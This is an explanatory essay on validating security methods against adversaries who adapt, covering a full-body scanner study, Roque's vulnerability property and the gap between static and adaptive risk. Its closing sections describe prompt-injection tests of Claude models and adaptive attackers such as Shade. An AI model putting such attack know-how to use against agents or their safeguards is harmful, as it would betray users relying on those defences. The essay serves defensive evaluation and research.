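# Validating a method that an adversary can adapt to: the vulnerability property and the limits of ordinary tests

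## Testing against nature and testing against an adversary

Validating a method means finding good reason to believe that it does what people use it for. A laboratory checks a thermometer in boiling water, and engineers load a bridge before it opens. Results like these usually carry over into later use, because the physical conditions do not change in response to the test. But some methods, such as spam filters, ciphers, fraud checks and airport searches, have to work against people who gain when the method fails. These people can study the method and change what they do, so a method that passed a competent, honest test may later stop working even though nothing in it has changed.

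The Rapiscan Secure 1000, a full-body airport scanner, is a well-documented case. It sweeps a narrow X-ray beam across a person and measures the radiation that scatters back. Flesh and steel scatter different amounts, so the resulting image can show what is under the clothing. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used the scanner at checkpoints from 2009 until 2013, in place of the walk-through metal detector. An operator looked at the images, and passengers whose images showed something odd got a pat-down.

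Neither the manufacturer nor the agencies that ran these scanners had published enough for outsiders to check how well the scanners worked. A team from three American universities then bought one on eBay, unused and with its manuals and schematics, from a dealer who had got it at a US government surplus auction. In *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner*, Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues (2014) report how it performed against two kinds of attacker.

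A naïve attacker, in their sense, is someone who does not change tactics in response to the scanner. The scanner did well against such attackers because the operator could see guns, knives and blocks of explosive on the image. This agrees with what Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, found when it tested a prototype in 1991.

To play an adaptive attacker, the team gave itself full knowledge of how the scanner works and the freedom to run trial scans, look at the images and adjust. Until the final confirming scans, the team used a torso phantom in place of a person. The phantom was a human skeleton inside material that responds to X-rays as soft tissue does. The team got firearms, knives, detonators and simulated plastic explosive past the machine. Outsiders working only from published material had already proposed some of the attacks, and the team confirmed that several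 of them work. But practicing on a machine mattered more than the team had expected. Its first attempts at a new approach often showed up on the image, and concealment became reliable only after rounds of trial scans and revision.

It is less certain how well these results apply to airports, because the unit dated from about September 2006 and the TSA's version had newer hardware and software. The team therefore concentrated on weaknesses in the basic design, which they suspected newer versions shared. A successful concealment also shows only that a gap exists, not how many real attackers would find it. Mowery and colleagues did not reject the TSA's claim that scanners of this class were the best available compromise. They thought that changes in procedure, such as adding a metal detector, would reduce the threat but not remove it.

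Sandia's result was correct, and the later team reproduced it. But it covered only people who don't try to evade the scanner, and the TSA also needed to know about people who do. In a university news release, Patringenaru's *Researchers Find Security Flaws in Backscatter X-ray Scanners* (2014), team member Hovav Shacham said the designers seem to have assumed that attackers would not have a machine to refine their attacks on. But at least one more unit was for sale on eBay for months after the team bought theirs.

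### The physicist and the chess player

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), had described this difference decades earlier in *Progress and Entropy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He wrote that a research physicist can take as long as the experiments need and "need not fear that nature will in time discover his tricks" and change its policy in response, whereas a soldier or a poker player has to fear that an opponent will.

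Wiener described the difference in theological terms. The scientist struggles with an Augustinian devil, which is only the measure of human weakness. Uncovering it may take every resource, but once uncovered it does not change its policy just to confuse people further. A Manichaean devil wants to win, so it keeps its policy secret, bluffs, and switches to another policy when it notices that someone has begun to understand the current one.

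Wiener concluded that a physicist's best moments matter most, because a failed experiment can always be followed by a better one, while a chess player's worst moments matter more, because an alert opponent needs only one mistake. A checkpoint is in the chess player's position. A scanner that catches ninety-nine ways of carrying a gun does little good if an attacker can find the hundredth. Wiener added that scientists get used to treating their opponent as honourable. He thought this habit was necessary for science but made scientists easy to dupe in war and politics.

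In *Pragmatism at War* (2001), the historian of science Peter Galison uses Wiener's image to classify operations research, game theory and cybernetics as the three "manichean sciences", fields whose opponent is an enemy in a war or a game. Nature, by contrast, is an antagonist that cannot change the rules midway. In an interview, *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), he explains that a Manichaean opponent can fake a move to the left and then go right.

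Galison later briefed JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, after the Department of Defense had asked the group whether computer security could be made more scientific. JASON's *Science of Cyber-Security* (2010) calls the field "science in the presence of adversaries" and notes that attacks evolve partly in response to the defences. The universe that astronomers study, by contrast, is not adversarial as far as anyone knows, and a well-posed question about it gets a repeatable answer. JASON also concluded that security metrics are based on what people have observed, so they cannot reflect a new kind of attack until somebody has seen it. Roque (2017), in *Validating Computer Security Methods*, traces this line of thought from Wiener through Galison to JASON, and gives the name "vulnerability property" to a method's exposure to an adversary who sets out to defeat it.

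The two devils are not entirely distinct, because some natural threats also adapt. JASON lists agriculture among the sciences that resemble computer security. Breeders make crops more resistant and farmers spray, but the pests come back. So a result can go out of date without anyone intending it. Human adversaries are different mainly because they can read about a defence and change their plans before they meet it, whereas a pest population adapts only by being exposed. Human adversaries can also lose interest in a target. JASON observes that banks, which once relied on armed guards and bullet-proof glass, now keep less cash in small branches, among other measures, and that the robbers have mostly gone elsewhere.

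### Terms for describing a test

A *method* is any procedure, tool or rule that someone uses to achieve a goal. The scanner is a method, and so is the rule that an odd image leads to a pat-down. A test is also a method, so an adversary may try to defeat the test itself. *Validation* means giving good reason to believe that a method does what people use it for. Roque treats the word as a synonym for justification. Testing the thermometer in boiling water is a small validation, in which the tester knows the right reading in advance and checks whether the thermometer shows it.

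An *adversary* is an intelligent party that can gain by making the method fail. A smuggler is an adversary, but a passenger who forgot a penknife in her coat pocket is not, even if the scanner misses the knife, because she gains nothing from the miss and did not choose the pocket with the scanner in mind. An adversary who acts on a system, or somebody who plays that part in a test, is usually called an *attacker*.

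A *threat model* states what the adversary wants, knows and can access, and what resources they have. Mowery and colleagues used more than one. In one, the adversary is a smuggler who goes through the scanner as a passenger and controls only what he carries and how he carries it. In another, the attacker has had access to the operator's console and can replace its software. The team showed that this attacker could install a malicious program that hid contraband from the operator whenever it detected a prearranged signal. A scanner could hold up well against the passenger but fail completely against the attacker with console access, so the claim that a scanner is secure can't be tested until the threat model is specified.

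Cryptographers are stricter than most about spelling out the adversary's assumed power. Roque lists some of the powers they may grant an adversary: seeing encrypted messages, seeing examples of encrypted messages next to the originals, or having a version of the cryptographic system to work with. JASON thought the rest of computer security could learn from this habit.

A *static test* uses attacks or conditions that were fixed without regard to the method under test. Running a new spam filter over last year's spam is a static test, because the spammers wrote those messages to get past other filters or with no filter in mind. Sandia's 1991 evaluation also seems to be a static test, because Mowery and colleagues found no sign that the evaluators had considered attackers who adapt.

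An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker designs or searches for to defeat a particular method. JASON gives the example of a malware author who buys the commercial anti-virus programs and alters the malware until none of them detects it. By 2010, online services had made this easier by running an uploaded file through many such programs for a fee and reporting the result.

That fee is part of an *attack budget*: the attempts, computing power, money or time that the attacker is allowed. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack cases in which the attacker reaches the goal, and it means little until the budget is known. Suppose that 100 malware authors each get one try against a detector and 3 get through. The attack success rate is 3%. Now let each author submit 50 variants, and suppose that every variant has the same 3% chance, independently of the others. The share of authors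 who get at least one file through is

$$1 - 0.97^{50} \approx 0.78,$$

or 78%, against the same detector. Independence is a crude assumption. If the variants are all much alike, extra tries help less than this, and if the author learns from each failure they can help a good deal more.

The budget of attempts should also include those an adversary makes in private. A smuggler caught at a checkpoint gets no second try, but one who owns a scanner can practice until an attack works and only then take it to the airport. Mowery and colleagues judged that such rehearsal substantially raises the chance of success on the first real attempt.

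With *white-box* access, the attacker sees the inside of the system, as the scanner's buyers did with its schematics and software. With *black-box* access, the attacker sees only the system's responses, like the malware author who uploads a file and reads the verdicts. Black-box access can be enough for an adaptive attack if the attacker gets many tries. An attacker can also get access without buying a machine. Mowery and colleagues mention colluding with a dishonest operator and patiently probing real installations.

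Testers have to choose how much to assume the attacker knows. The standard choice in cryptography is *Kerckhoffs's principle*, named after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows everything about it except the key. A good combination lock meets this standard. A burglar who owns the same model and has the maker's drawings still needs the combination, and if the combination gets out, the owner can set a new one. A body scanner has no equivalent of the combination. Once attackers have learned how to get past it, the operator has no easy way to make that knowledge useless. Specialists disagree about how far keeping the design or the machine itself out of attackers' reach can make up for that.

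Ordinary door locks show how long such a weakness can go unnoticed. JASON describes lock bumping, a simple technique that opens the common types of lock after a little practice. The locks had always been vulnerable to it, but this hardly mattered until the technique became popular around 2005. A researcher who had surveyed burglaries in the 1990s would probably have rated those locks well, and the rating would have been accurate for that decade. When does passing a test give any reason to expect a particular result once the adversary knows the method?

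## How to decide whether a method depends on the adversary not adapting

Whether a test result will still hold after an adversary studies the method depends on the method's vulnerability property. Roque defines this property as how far "an adversary can intentionally invalidate a method's ability to support a mission", judged from a stated perspective and within a stated scope.

Roque (2018), in *Prediction in Cyber Security*, uses the word "extent" because a method can lose some of its usefulness without losing all of it. If a filter stopped 99 of every 100 spam messages last year and stops 90 now, it is less useful but still worth running. Roque describes the same kind of loss in an arms race, where one side develops a new technology to solve a problem, but the other side has already been working on its own next generation of technology. The loss is the extent to which the second technology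 has made the first irrelevant, so an adversary can take away much of a method's value before anyone has used it.

Roque explains "intentionally" with a botanist who studies plants in a wildlife park that has both floods and tigers. A flood will not adapt if she stays near high ground, but if she stays near a safe truck, a tiger may learn to creep in between her and the truck. The tiger's attack counts as intentional under the definition because it is purposeful and reacts to what she does, even though the tiger attacks out of hunger and has no interest in stopping botany. Similarly, a network intruder who reads everybody's traffic while hunting for one target violates the privacy of many people he has never thought about.

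A method's "mission" is the task it is meant to help with. A method can work as designed and still stop helping with its mission. When Mowery's team hid guns from the airport scanner, the machine still measured scattered X-rays, but its images no longer helped an operator find guns.

Perspective matters because the parties may not agree that they are in conflict. Roque imagines a terrorist who mails bombs to university scholars. The terrorist sees the scholars as part of a political struggle, while the scholars think they are just doing research. If asked, they would honestly but wrongly say that nobody wanted to stop their work. An intelligence officer secretly watching both sides knows more than either.

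### The decision tree

Roque sorts methods with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Can an adversary intentionally invalidate the method? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
2. Is the method part of an effort to disrupt that same adversary's mission? If so, the method is *adversary interactive*. If not, it is *adversary present*.
3. Is the method's subject a conflict between adversaries? If so, the method is *adversary modelling*. If not, it is *non-adversarial*.

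One of his adversary interactive examples is a hacking contest in which each team keeps a flawed server running while breaking into the other teams' servers. Another is a criminal trial, where each lawyer builds a story about the defendant and attacks the other lawyer's story. Cryptography is adversary present because the eavesdropper attacks the people communicating, who do not attack back. Academic peer review is also adversary present. The reviewers look for flaws and the author may answer them, but nobody expects the author to attack the reviewers.

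Roque illustrates adversary modelling with an ecologist who studies lynxes and hares, which are adversaries of each other but not of the ecologist. Chemistry is non-adversarial because chemists have to overcome only chance and their own ignorance.

The same activity can get a different label when the scope changes. Roque describes a truck speeding through a combat zone, swerving occasionally in case enemies are nearby, while an aircraft that the driver hasn't noticed waits for a clear shot. Within that encounter, the truck is adversary present. But if it is carrying ammunition to an anti-aircraft gun that is tracking the same aircraft, the truck is adversary interactive within the operation as a whole.

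A change of use can have the same effect. The ecologist studies animal populations in a wildlife preserve to keep them stable. A security researcher reads her studies and applies their theory to a conflict with an opponent on a computer network. The opponent can read the studies too, and change its behaviour so that the theory no longer fits. The theory still works for the ecologist, because the lynxes and hares behave as before. Roque calls the change from the ecologist's use to the researcher's an *adversarial shift*.

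Roque then adds a twist that he calls fanciful, in which the opponent secretly corrupts the ecologist's data to mislead the security researcher. The ecologist's numbers no longer make sense, and she doesn't know why. She can refuse to get involved, but Roque thinks she would be wise to guard her data from then on, as she would her credit card details. Her methods would then be adversary present, even if she stayed out of the conflict.

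Labels can also change within a single incident. A network administrator who scans every file for malware is guarding against any possible intruder, so she is adversary present. If she finds a program that records keystrokes and starts watching for the person who planted it, she becomes adversary interactive. Once she believes the program is gone, she goes back to general precautions, but by then the intruder has noticed the removal and is planning a response to her.

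### Four ways a method can stop being valid

An adversary is only one of the things that can invalidate a method. Roque distinguishes four kinds of invalidation, any of which could affect a company's spam filter.

- *Technical invalidation* means that the method doesn't work as designed. For example, a programming error makes the filter skip every message that has an attachment.
- *Adversarial invalidation* means that an opponent has undermined or counteracted the method. Spammers start to put their text inside pictures, which the filter cannot read.
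- *Contextual invalidation* happens when ordinary technological change leaves the method behind. The staff move their conversations to a chat service, and a filter built for email has little left to do.
- *Operational invalidation* happens when the method doesn't suit the task. The company puts the filter on the mailbox to which customers forward suspicious messages for inspection, and it throws away exactly what the inspectors need.

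Ordinary tests are good at finding the programming error. Roque notes that each branch of computer security has settled ways of validating the technical part, such as a proof or a user study. The other three kinds have no settled methods, and he asks only that a validation identify how each could happen, detect it when it does, and specify how to respond.

When a method fails in use, the kind of failure may not be obvious. In his later paper, Roque describes an analyst who has to predict what a piece of malware will do. The prediction may be wrong because the analyst's software has a bug, because the experiment was badly designed, because the analyst typed "0x00AB" instead of "0x00BA", or because the computer under attack has a feature nobody knew about. It may also be wrong because the malware behaves differently when it detects that someone is watching. The adversary causes only this last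 failure, and a better-designed experiment would not stop the malware's developers from changing the next version.

### Questions for a practitioner

Roque's definition describes what to look for but not how to find it. The six questions below are drawn from that definition and from cases like the airport scanner, and are not an established checklist.

1. Who gains if the method fails? The gain need not have anything to do with the method's purpose, as the tiger shows. If nobody gains, the other questions hardly matter.
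2. Can they learn how it works? They might read a published rule, buy a copy of the machine, talk to a former employee or simply probe.
3. Do they control what it measures? A passenger decides what to carry and where to carry it, but has no say in how steel scatters X-rays.
4. What does it cost them to change that? Rewording a spam message costs almost nothing. Some changes cost the adversary the whole point of the attack. A smuggler who leaves the gun at home will get past any scanner, but then the scanner has done its job.
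5. Do they see whether an attempt worked? Without feedback, an adversary cannot tell a good trick from a bad one.
6. How fast can they respond? What matters here is their speed compared with the speed at which the defender can notice and repair a failure.

A method can do badly on these questions and still be worth using. Roque recounts a ruse from before the Battle of Midway in 1942. American naval intelligence was reading Japanese messages about a target called "AF" and suspected that this meant the base on Midway. It sent Midway an order by undersea cable, which the Japanese could not intercept, to report a problem with its water supply in an unencrypted transmission. Several days later, the Americans decrypted a Japanese message saying that AF had a water problem. The method depended on the Japanese not knowing that their messages were being read, since otherwise they could have planted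 a false answer. It worked because it had to work only once, before they found out.

Most methods have to work for much longer, and the answers to the six questions can change in that time. For example, in April 2026 Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, was settling bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris with readings from a station at Charles de Gaulle airport that belonged to Météo-France, the national weather service. The station's thermometer jumped by about 4°C on the evening of April 6 and by about 5°C on the evening of April 15. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the second jump, from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in twelve minutes, came after the air had begun to cool. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one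 trader bet $119 on an unusually warm April 15 and made a profit of $21,398. An analytics firm found that no other station in the area had recorded the jump. Météo-France inspected the equipment and filed a complaint with the airport police. Weather watchers online guessed that someone had used a lighter or a cordless hairdryer, but when these reports appeared in late April, the police were still investigating and nobody had proved tampering.

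If somebody did heat the sensor, all six questions are easy to answer. A bettor stood to gain, and the betting site published which station it used. The bettor could raise the reading without changing the temperature of the city by warming the air around one thermometer, which may have cost no more than a hairdryer. The station's data showed whether the trick had worked, and the bettor could try again nine days later.

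Polymarket took bets on the readings of Météo-France's thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport, though Météo-France had not asked anyone to bet on them. Pilots and air traffic controllers rely on those readings for takeoffs and landings, and a person who warmed the sensor for money may not have thought about them at all. Roque's fanciful twist about the ecologist's data has much the same structure. Insurance money was also involved, since one of the people who spotted the odd readings runs a firm that certifies weather insurance for clients there, and these policies pay out when specified conditions occur, without proof of loss. On April 19 Polymarket switched its Paris bets to a sensor at another airport, Le Bourget, which moved the bettors' motive for tampering to that sensor.

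The table applies the six questions to four methods and adds the outcome of Roque's tree. The entries describe typical cases, and a different scope would change some of them.

| | Weather forecast | Antibiotic | Spam filter | Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains if it fails? | Usually nobody, though a bettor can gain from a false sensor reading | Bacteria that survive the drug | Spammers | Eavesdroppers |
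| Can they learn how it works? | Yes, but this doesn't help anyone change the weather | No | Partly, by sending messages to their own accounts | Yes, everything except the key |
| Do they control what it measures or acts on? | Not the weather, but possibly a sensor | They vary by mutation, without choosing to | Yes, nearly all of the message | Sometimes they can get texts of their choice encrypted |
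| What does change cost them? | Little, if they can reach the sensor | Often slower growth when the drug is absent | Very little | Computing time for each key they try |
| Do they see whether an attempt worked? | Yes, in the published reading | No, but the survivors multiply | Yes, in their own accounts | Usually, because the right key gives readable text |
| How fast can they respond? | Within days | Over many generations of bacteria | Within hours | At leisure, on recorded messages |
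| Roque's outcome | Non-adversarial, but a reading that settles bets is adversary present | Non-adversarial, because there is no intent | Adversary present, or interactive when aimed at one particular gang | Adversary present |

The cipher gets some of the worst answers in the table, yet a good cipher may be the hardest of the four methods to defeat. So the six questions show how much opportunity and reason an adversary has to adapt, but not how much adapting would achieve. To judge that, the practitioner can apply Kerckhoffs's principle and ask what an adversary who knows the whole design would still need to defeat the method. An adversary would still need the cipher's key, while a spammer who knows a filter's exact rules may only need to reword a message.

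This also exposes a flaw in Roque's tree, whose opening question is whether an adversary *can* invalidate the method. For a cipher that nobody can break, the answer is no, so the tree would classify the cipher as adversary modelling or non-adversarial. Roque clearly doesn't intend this, because he gives cryptography as an example of adversary present. The tree works better if the opening question is whether an adversary has reason to try, and the chance of success is considered separately.

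### Adaptation without intent

The antibiotic is harder to classify under the definition. In a large population of bacteria, a few may carry a mutation that lets them survive a dose. The drug kills the rest, and the survivors' descendants take over. No bacterium has discovered or planned anything, so there is no intentional invalidation, and the tree classifies the drug as non-adversarial, like a thermometer in boiling water. Yet an antibiotic can pass its trials, go into use and then stop working because of how the bacteria responded to it. A bacterial population falls between the flood and the tiger because it changes in response to the treatment, but without any purpose.

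Evolved resistance differs from a human response in ways that matter for testing. Bacteria, like JASON's crop pests, adapt through exposure, so keeping a drug's workings secret would not slow them down. If a resistant strain is common in a hospital, laboratory samples will tend to show it, whereas a smuggler who has found a way past a checkpoint may save it for the one flight that matters. A long run without failures is therefore better evidence that the drug works than that the checkpoint does. Selection also mostly keeps changes that help right away, while a person can carry out a long plan whose steps are useless until the last one is done.

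But people can also adapt by something close to selection. A spammer might send a thousand random rewordings and copy whichever ones get through, without understanding how the filter works. Roque's definition covers the spammer, who has a purpose, but not bacteria that evolve resistance to penicillin, although the filter and the drug both gradually become less effective. Someone who only wants to know how long a test result will hold can ignore intent and ask whether anything adapts to the method. Intent matters more when choosing a remedy. Using an antibiotic sparingly slows resistance, and keeping a search procedure confidential may slow a smuggler, but neither remedy would help much with the other problem.

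### What the definition leaves open

"Extent" implies a quantity, but Roque gives no scale for it. Two people who agree that body scanners and spam filters both have the vulnerability property could still have no way to settle which has more of it. One possible scale, which Roque doesn't propose, is the gap between how often a method fails against a fixed set of attacks and how often it fails against an adversary who adapts, for a given threat model and attack budget. The first step of his tree requires a yes or no, so whoever uses it has to decide how much vulnerability is enough to count.

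The result also depends on the scope, which the user picks. Nearly every method has an adversary if the scope is wide enough, because someone somewhere might attack the person using it, and hardly any method has one if the scope is narrow enough. The Paris thermometer is non-adversarial if the scope includes only Météo-France and the airport, but adversary present if it includes the people betting on the reading. Roque is right that the answer varies with the circumstances of use. But a vendor who picks the scope after seeing the test results can get whatever answer suits the product, so the scope has to be recorded before the test begins.

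### Adversaries as an excuse

In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot warn against exempting security from the usual standards of evidence on the grounds that an adversary can undo any result. They grant that intelligent, adaptive adversaries are one of the field's major challenges. But astronomers can't move stars to run an experiment, and life scientists have to deal with pathogens that evolve, and both still do science. Herley and van Oorschot write that pleading uniqueness to escape scientific standards is "common in unscientific fields".

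One example is the rule that a password must include capitals, digits and special characters. Experts recommended it in the late 1970s because they assumed it would push people towards random-looking passwords. Hardly anybody tested this assumption for three decades. Testing was difficult, partly because systems stored passwords in scrambled form, and when researchers did test it, they found that the rule did not have the predicted effect. The rule's failure had little to do with an adaptive adversary. It depended on what people type when a website demands a digit, which an ordinary study can establish. Many security methods rest partly on such facts about people, and the presence of an adversary is no reason to leave them untested.

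Herley and van Oorschot also point out that observers can see a system fail but can never see that it is secure, because security in the everyday sense includes the future. Vague claims of vulnerability have a similar problem. If someone says that a clever enough adversary could defeat a method, and years of attacks then fail, they can always reply that the adversaries weren't clever enough. Nobody can test this claim, or the claim that a scanner is secure, without a threat model.

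Roque cites their warning and denies making such an excuse. He says he uses the unusual properties of security to work out what a good validation has to include. His answer is fair as far as the definition goes. If someone claims that a filter works only while spammers don't know its rules, a tester can take the rules and try to get a message through.

The rest of his answer is weaker. To validate the ways people validate methods, Roque turns to the critical analysis of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, in which people identify the facts, determine their causes, and investigate the means people used and the intentions behind them. Roque values the exercise partly because it trains people for conflicts nobody has foreseen, and he concludes that the best way to validate a method "is people".

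Jonathan Spring, a security researcher, objects to this use of strategic theory in *What can infosec learn from strategic theory?*, on the blog Bentham's Gaze. He agrees that active adversaries make it hard to build up knowledge, and he accepts the three parts as an outline. But he asks how an analyst should carry out each one, and he thinks modern statistics and philosophy of science answer this in far more detail than a book from the 1820s. He also doubts that a theory about warring states applies easily to his grandmother's dealings with spammers. These objections don't affect the definition of the vulnerability property or the decision tree.

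In *Practicing a Science of Security* (2017), Spring, Moore and Pym had already argued that results don't have to last to be scientific. They criticise Herley and van Oorschot for relying on an outdated philosophy of science, though they accept many of the pair's practical recommendations. One of their examples is an automated experiment that runs malware in a sealed-off environment, records which internet addresses it tries to contact, and publishes those addresses so that networks can block them. This may take fifteen minutes. The malware's authors can move to new addresses, so the list may soon be out of date, but another can be made quickly. Anyone relying on a certification that takes a year has to assume that the adversary will change much more slowly.

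## What an ordinary test measures and what it leaves out

Most tests estimate how often a method fails against a fixed set of attacks, not how often it fails against an adversary who adapts. Two short formulas show why the first rate can be low no matter how high the second is.

### An average and a maximum

Suppose a company is testing a spam filter. Let $m$ stand for the method, here the filter. Let $x$ stand for a case, such as one spammer trying to get one advertisement into one mailbox, and $a$ for an attack, such as a particular wording of the advertisement. The loss $\ell(m,x,a)$ is 1 if the attack reaches its goal and 0 if it doesn't. The *fixed risk* of the method is

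$$R_{\text{fixed}}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim Q}\big[\ell(m,x,a)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $P$ is the distribution of cases, and $Q$ is a distribution of attacks that the tester chose without regard to $m$. If the company tests on last year's spam, $Q$ is the mix of wordings that spammers sent last year. A static test estimates the fixed risk by drawing cases and attacks at random and calculating the share of attacks that succeed.

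The *adaptive risk* is

$$R_{\text{adaptive}}(m,B) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Big[\max_{a \in A_B(m,x)} \ell(m,x,a)\Big],$$

where $A_B(m,x)$ is the set of attacks that the attacker can find and carry out against $m$ in case $x$ with an attack budget of $B$. The maximum is 1 if at least one of these attacks works and 0 if none does. The adaptive risk is therefore the attack success rate of somebody who makes the best possible use of the budget.

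Suppose the filter stops every message except those containing the words "lawnmower futures", which appeared in one spam message in a million last year. The fixed risk is 0.000001. But a spammer who learns this can put the words in every message, so the adaptive risk is 1. Rarer words would bring the fixed risk even closer to zero without changing the adaptive risk.

A static test can limit the adaptive risk only if it covers everything within the attacker's reach. Suppose the tester draws each reachable attack with a probability of at least $q$. In any case where some attack works, a random draw then picks a working attack with probability at least $q$, so

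$$R_{\text{fixed}} \ge q\,R_{\text{adaptive}}, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad R_{\text{adaptive}} \le \frac{R_{\text{fixed}}}{q}.$$

Suppose a smuggler has only ten ways to carry a knife and the tester tries them equally often. Then $q$ is 0.1, and a fixed risk of 1% limits the adaptive risk to 10%. With a thousand ways, the limit is 1,000%, which is uninformative because a risk can't exceed 100%. The same problem arises with email, which can be worded in far more than a thousand ways.

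### What a clean result supports

Now suppose the company draws 300 spam messages and the filter stops all of them. The fixed risk may still be above zero, because the filter could have been lucky. If the true fixed risk is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%. For 300 trials, that is

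$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099,$$

or about 1%. As a shortcut, no successes in $n$ trials gives a 95% upper bound of roughly $3/n$.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 messages are ten variants each of 30 tricks, and the variants of a trick succeed or fail together, the company has run closer to 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%. The calculation also assumes that later attacks will come from the same distribution as the 300 messages. A spammer who knows the filter's rules doesn't pick a message at random from last year's spam, so the 1% bound doesn't apply to him.

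More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. The bound falls to 0.1% with 3,000 clean trials and to 0.01% with 30,000, but the extra trials only measure the fixed risk more precisely. Even 30,000 messages have just a 3% chance of including "lawnmower futures". If no spammer used the words last year, the company could test on all of last year's spam and never find the gap.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) write in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that a static benchmark measured "resistance to a known attack set" but people misread the result as resistance to attackers.

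The score can also understate even the fixed risk if the developers tuned the method on the attacks in the test. Suppose they try 20 versions of a filter on the same 100 spam messages, and every version has a true failure rate of 5%. Any one version has about a 4% chance of letting through no more than one of the 100. But if the versions fail independently, there is a 53% chance that at least one of the 20 does this well. The developers would naturally pick that version and report a failure rate of 1% or less.

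A fresh sample of last year's spam would expose this mistake, but it would not expose a filter that has learned to recognise last year's wordings instead of whatever makes a message spam, because the sample contains the same wordings. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) criticises researchers who test defences for language models on published lists of attack prompts. These prompts worked against some earlier model when they were published. A developer can block all of them without making the attacker's job much harder, since the attacker can write new ones.

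### Repeated attempts

An attacker may also get many tries. In November 2025, the AI developer Anthropic released the language model Claude Opus 4.5 with a system card, a document about the developer's tests of the model. Several tests measured *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the system act for the attacker.

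For one of these tests, the security firm Gray Swan used attacks that thousands of people had refined against various models in an online arena, selecting those that had worked on more than one model. It then measured how often an attacker succeeded within one, ten and a hundred attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, as the earlier calculation for malware authors assumes, the rate would be $1-0.953^{10}$, or about 38%, after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred.

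The real rates are lower because some cases are harder to attack than others. Attackers succeed quickly in the easy cases, where further attempts add nothing to the count, and nearly always fail in the hard ones. For any given average success rate per attempt, differences between cases can only lower the share of cases in which an attacker succeeds within $k$ attempts. The last column of the table shows a simple model in which attackers never succeed in 37% of cases and each attempt on the rest has a 7.5% chance of success.

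| Attempts | Reported for Opus 4.5 | Same chance in every case | 37% of cases never fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The simple model fits well, but three numbers can't confirm it. The resistant cases might instead have a one in 10,000 chance of falling at each attempt. Few of them would then fall within 100 attempts, but most would fall within 10,000. So a one-attempt rate is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do, and a hundred-attempt rate doesn't show whether the remaining cases are safe or would fall after more attempts.

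These figures also measure repetition more than adaptation, because Gray Swan fixed the pool of attacks beforehand. Anthropic expected attackers to do better if they had enough time to work on specific weaknesses. It tested coding tasks separately with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. When Opus 4.5 reasoned at length before acting, Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. These rates are lower than those from the fixed pool, but the tasks were different, so the results don't show which attacker was stronger.

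In July 2026, Anthropic reported that 0.56% of attempts succeeded against a newer model, Claude Opus 5, across 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, that number would have been about 27. The successes were concentrated in fewer scenarios, so a company whose agent resembles one of the 13 would learn little from the overall rate.

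### The same test with a stronger attacker

In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct comparison in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Gray Swan had built a second version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions attacked Opus 5 on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The old version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and broke 27 scenarios. The new one succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and broke all 40. (The old version's figures differ from July's because in September some requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8, when a safety filter flagged them.)

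The stronger attacker reversed which system looked safer. The old Shade succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, a higher rate than against Opus 5. The new Shade's rate against Fable 5.1 rose to 56.87%, but this was lower than its rate against Opus 5. All of the new Shade's successes against Fable 5.1 came from requests that the safety filter had sent to Opus 4.8, so the result describes the whole system and not the newer model alone. The reversal still matters to a buyer choosing the more secure of the two systems.

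Anthropic says the new Shade reflects a "highly permissive threat model", in which Gray Swan trains the attacker on the same scenarios that it later attacks. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are targeting, and many failed attempts raise the risk of detection. Nasr and colleagues would rather overestimate the attacker than underestimate it. They give it ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, and they argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of processors was never secure in the way that a good cipher is. The two groups disagree about how large the set $A_B$ in the formula should be. Anthropic's objection is a reasonable warning against reading 90.93% as a forecast of real break-ins, but 2.68% isn't a forecast either, because nobody knows whether real attackers will be as weak as the old Shade.

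An adaptive test can also understate the risk from an adaptive attacker, because the tester may miss the best attack. Narisetty and colleagues tested a defence called Progent on a small language model. A fixed list of attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, while an attack they designed against the defence succeeded only 2.6% of the time. A real attacker could have used the fixed list, so the best adaptive attack must succeed at least 4.2% of the time. They present the result as one small data point and leave open what a stronger search would find.

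### Ordinary change and adversarial change

Test results also go out of date without an attacker. A filter tuned on last year's email will encounter new slang and products. Statisticians call this *distribution shift*, and an adapting adversary can seem like another example of it.

The size of an ordinary shift limits the damage it can do. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the most that the average of any score between 0 and 1 can differ between them. The filter's loss is such a score, and its average is the failure rate, so if the distance between last year's messages and this year's is $\delta$, the failure rate can rise by at most $\delta$. For example, if 5% of messages are of a new kind and the rest are as before, the failure rate can rise by at most five percentage points.

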